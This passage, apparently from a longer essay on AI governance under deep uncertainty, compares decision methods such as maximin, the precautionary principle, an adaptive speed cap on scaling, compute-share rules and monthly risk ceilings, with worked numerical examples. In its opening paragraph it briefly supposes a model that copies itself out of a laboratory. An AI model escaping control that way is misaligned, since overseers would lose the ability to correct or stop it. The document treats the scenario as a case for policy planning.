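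*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends this method for AI companies' safety policies. Mengesha argues that planning around one forecast leads either to deadlock over the forecast or to overconfidence in it. People who disagree about how likely a disaster is can still tell each other what they would do if one began. Mengesha therefore proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file their plans for specified scenarios. One scenario, which existing policies don't clearly cover, is a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself. Companies might have to post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act as promised.

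This is a proposal to use the method, not an application of it. Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, claims more broadly that such methods can repair fractured conversations among experts, decision makers and the public. For advanced AI, someone would first have to build a model that people on different sides accept as a fair test of their plans.

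### The precautionary principle

Winter and Bullock describe the precautionary approach as acting to prevent harm without waiting for complete scientific certainty. For AI, this could mean strict regulation, extensive testing before release or a moratorium on some research. A mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment states that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Few people would reject that, but it doesn't specify how much to spend on protection. A stronger version, close to maximin, would forbid a technology until its developers had shown that it was safe.

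There is a good argument for acting before the evidence is complete. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI with a pandemic. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when people know least about it, and may achieve nothing by the time officials understand the disease. So the case for a strong measure can weaken as the evidence improves. Kolt and colleagues want governments to be able to act early, on a large scale, and to adjust as they learn.

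The main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that action and inaction may both end in catastrophe. Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the principle forbids everything, including the precautions. Winter and Bullock mention that strict rules may drive AI development to places with less oversight. A world that gave up advanced AI might also suffer an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped.

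Maximin fails in the same way. The pause scores 35 when safety is hard, but that score is an average that includes a 59 percent chance of catastrophe, so the pause's worst outcome is 0. If relinquishment could also end in extinction from another cause, its worst outcome is 0 too. All three options then tie, because maximin doesn't distinguish a likely catastrophe from a remote one.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a narrower principle in 2006, drawing on John Rawls. He argued that maximin is reasonable only when people have little idea of the probabilities, care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and find the worst results of the other options unacceptable. The possibilities they consider must also be realistic. The running example doesn't meet the second condition, because relinquishment guarantees only half of what success would bring. Somebody who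 scored relinquishment at 90 would meet it, but would also relinquish under expected utility whenever p was above 10 percent. The principle is therefore most convincing in cases where its recommendations differ least from those of expected utility.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a rule with a good worst case that still makes use of new evidence. Their model has a regulator and one firm, which can scale up a technology by developing it further or deploying it more widely. They assume that:

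- The technology is either good or bad, and the regulator and the firm start with the same probability of each.
- The further the firm scales it up, the more society gains if it is good and loses if it is bad.
- Nobody can scale it back down.
- Both learn from the scaling itself and from the passage of time, and the firm learns at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm is at least as willing to gamble as society, because it may get too much of the gain or bear too little of the harm.

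The regulator does not know how the firm learns or how far the firm's interests differ from society's. It can impose almost any form of tax or limit, and it judges each rule by the average result under the least favourable kind of firm.

The best rule is the speed cap they recommend. The regulator uses only its own information to work out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, and forbids the firm to go faster. The firm may go slower, and the regulator revises the cap as evidence arrives.

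In an invented example, a good technology at scale x is worth 20x a year, and a bad one does 5x² of harm a year. The regulator starts with a 60 percent probability that the technology is good. After a year, evidence will move this to 80 or 40 percent, with equal chances, and the second year is the last. If people could undo the scaling, the best scale for the first year would be 3. Because they can't, the regulator caps the scale at about 2.3. It raises the cap to 8 after good news and leaves it unchanged after bad news. A firm that counted only half of the harm would have chosen a scale of about 4.6 in the first year.

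No rule can guarantee more than this cap does. The firm might know exactly what the regulator knows, and then the regulator can't do better than controlling the technology itself. The proof also shows that other firms never make the result worse. Since the firm is at least as willing as society to take risks, it stays below the cap only when its information makes restraint worthwhile, and then society benefits too. A tax lacks this protection, because a rate that restrains a firm that counts half of the harm may be too low for one that counts none of it.

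Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that the cap is time-consistent, meaning that whatever happens, the regulator never has a reason to replace the rest of the rule with another. Rules can fail this test in three ways. The firm may change its speed to get gentler treatment later. The regulator may learn that the firm is not the kind that justified a harsh provision. Or the technology may have spread so far that enforcing the original rule no longer makes sense. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule whose guarantee holds for every kind of learning and every firm in the model.

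Governments can't easily bind their successors. A threat to close a company for 20 years after a small violation might work well in theory, but a later government would probably not carry it out. It would, however, want to keep the speed limit if it had the same aims and evidence.

The result also holds when waiting gives people time to make a bad technology good, for example through safety research. But the model leaves out rival firms and countries, and it assumes the regulator can enforce the cap perfectly. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the firm but not about the technology. With no further learning, the cap in the example would be 3 at a 60 percent probability that the technology is good and 8 at 80 percent, so two regulators who disagreed about the danger could both follow the theorem and set very different caps.

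### Four ways to pace AI development

IFP, an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research. The AI Futures Project responded with four options for US regulators.

| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to serve customers | They can prepare data and more efficient methods for later |
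| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when systems are weaker |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors must decide what counts as AI research |
| Cap on risk | At most a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per company per month | Assessors may be wrong, or give in to pressure |

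The group would start with the pause as a stopgap, move to one of the two middle options, and introduce the cap on risk once assessors were ready. The second option requires companies to publish their results because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from work that makes AI more capable. A company gains little by passing off the latter as safety research if its competitors can use the results too.

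Regulators can enforce the first three options without anyone agreeing on the probability of catastrophe. Under the cap on risk, outside assessors with the same access as employees would each estimate a company's risk, and the regulator would average their estimates. The cap would reward a company for using a slower but safer design, which a limit on computing power would not. It would also make the law depend on the disputed probabilities. The AI Futures Project admits that a risk of 1 percent a month is enormously high. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

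### A ceiling on danger and a limit on delay

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan asks when a regulator can guarantee both that the monthly danger will stay below a ceiling and that AI development will not fall too far behind schedule.

The scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's figures of 18 months and 75 percent. The maximum hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies combined, or about 1.6 percent a month for each. No stage of development may come more than 12 months late, which is about how long a rival would need to catch up.

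Without any safety research, simply running the final system would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Research must therefore halve the hazard almost six times. Gan measures productivity relative to the same fitted value as before, about 8 percent of later hazard removed by a month of work at the usual level. At that value, with all computing power in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months and the whole job takes 17.2. The regulator has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 of permitted delay. In general, productivity must be at least

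ln(h/c) / (m × T)

where h is the final system's hazard, c is the ceiling, m is the fastest monthly fall in the logarithm of the hazard at the fitted productivity (0.236), and T is the time available. This gives 4.05/(0.236 × 30), or 0.57. If research is less productive than that, no policy can keep both promises.

Even a productivity of 0.57 may not be enough, because that threshold leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore examines a policy in which the company puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, without making its AI more capable, and then follows its original development path a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the path needs only 12.5 percent of it instead of 50. With the rest going to safety research, the company keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69. Gan can't say whether some other policy would work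 between 0.57 and 0.69.

At a productivity of 0.69, learning first lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8 percent, but customers receive nothing for 30 months. The table compares learning first with two milder versions.

| Policy | Productivity needed | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 100% | 13% |
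| Learn for 7.5 months, then put 40% into safety | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% |
| Learn for 12 months, then put the usual 5% into safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% |

The five-year losses look small because services grow so fast that most of their value comes late. Evidence about research productivity is worth a lot to customers, because a regulator who could rule out productivity below the fitted value would need to take only 4.1 percent of five-year services instead of 13 percent.

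These figures assume that what researchers learn from early systems still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge is lost as AI advances, learning first requires research productivity above the fitted value. A later pause can then be better, especially if stronger systems also make research more productive. In one such case, the best 12-month pause starts after about nine months and leaves a 27 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. But a regulator can't wait that long if the hazard would exceed the ceiling before then.

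Gan's required productivities stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25, 10 or 5 percent rather than 75 percent, as long as the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. If the ceiling stayed at 0.0492 and the risk were 25 percent, the 0.57 figure would fall to about 0.35, with everything else unchanged.

If research is less productive than the regulator hoped, a ceiling on monthly hazard leads to a longer delay, which grows to 25 months at half the fitted productivity and 52 months at a quarter. With fixed shares of computing power, the dates stay the same but the danger grows. A monthly ceiling also doesn't keep the total risk low by itself, since 30 months at exactly the ceiling would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe.

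Gan also tests the rules under ten models of how safety research might work, much as robust decision making recommends. Gan sets each of the four rules below so that it uses about a year of delay when research productivity is at its fitted value.

| Rule | Change in the chance of catastrophe across the ten versions |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Falls by 15 to 71 points |
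| Pause with freed computing power in safety research | Falls by 21 to 68 points |
| Ceiling on hazard | Between a rise of 24 points and a fall of 74 |
| Older models for AI research | Between a rise of 12 points and a fall of 36 |

A regulator who followed maximin would choose the pause with safety research, which lowers the risk by at least 21 points in every version. The ceiling has both the best and the worst result of all the options, depending on the version.

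### Which possibilities count

Defenders of expected utility have a strong reply to all these methods. Every worst-case rule needs a list of cases, and whoever writes the list has to leave some out, because otherwise the worst case for almost any policy is extinction. They usually leave out the cases they consider too unlikely, which is a judgment about probability that the rule doesn't require them to state.

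In the running example, suppose the government treats a range of values for p as plausible and picks the option with the best worst-case expected utility over that range. No option does better as p rises, so the government only needs to compare the top of the range with the same thresholds of 30 and 70 percent. It relinquishes if its range includes the AI Futures Project's 75 percent, and develops now if its range goes no higher than Samotsvety's 25 percent.

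The search for failures has the same weakness when analysts use it to rank options. Of the original three options, the pause passed in the most futures, 44 of 56. If the analyst had considered only values of p up to 35 percent, developing now would have passed in 27 of 28 futures and the pause in 19. In the online discussion *model based policy analysis under deep uncertainty*, a supporter of these methods accepts the charge of arbitrariness but replies that some ways of selecting scenarios are better than others.

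The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk by "actual or reasonably foreseeable" harm. Kolt and colleagues object that this definition largely ignores how unpredictably failures spread through connected systems.

Gan's guarantee also depends on what the regulator can rule out. If there is a 20 percent chance that productivity is below 0.69, learning first has a 20 percent chance of exceeding the ceiling. A regulator who can't rule out that research will achieve nothing can't promise this ceiling. Minimum shares lowered the chance of catastrophe in all ten of Gan's versions, but if research achieves nothing, they would raise it by about 5 percentage points, because the slower schedule would keep dangerous systems running for longer.

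An analyst can use expected utility without claiming to know p precisely. The government in the example only needs to decide whether p is below 30 percent, above 70 percent or in between, and it can publish its answer for others to dispute. The other methods are more useful for inventing plans than for choosing between them. For example, the search through 56 futures led to the addition of an alarm and an exit to the plain pause. At p = 40 percent, with the original 41 percent chance that research succeeds, the revised pause has an expected utility of about 79, compared with 65 for the plain pause.
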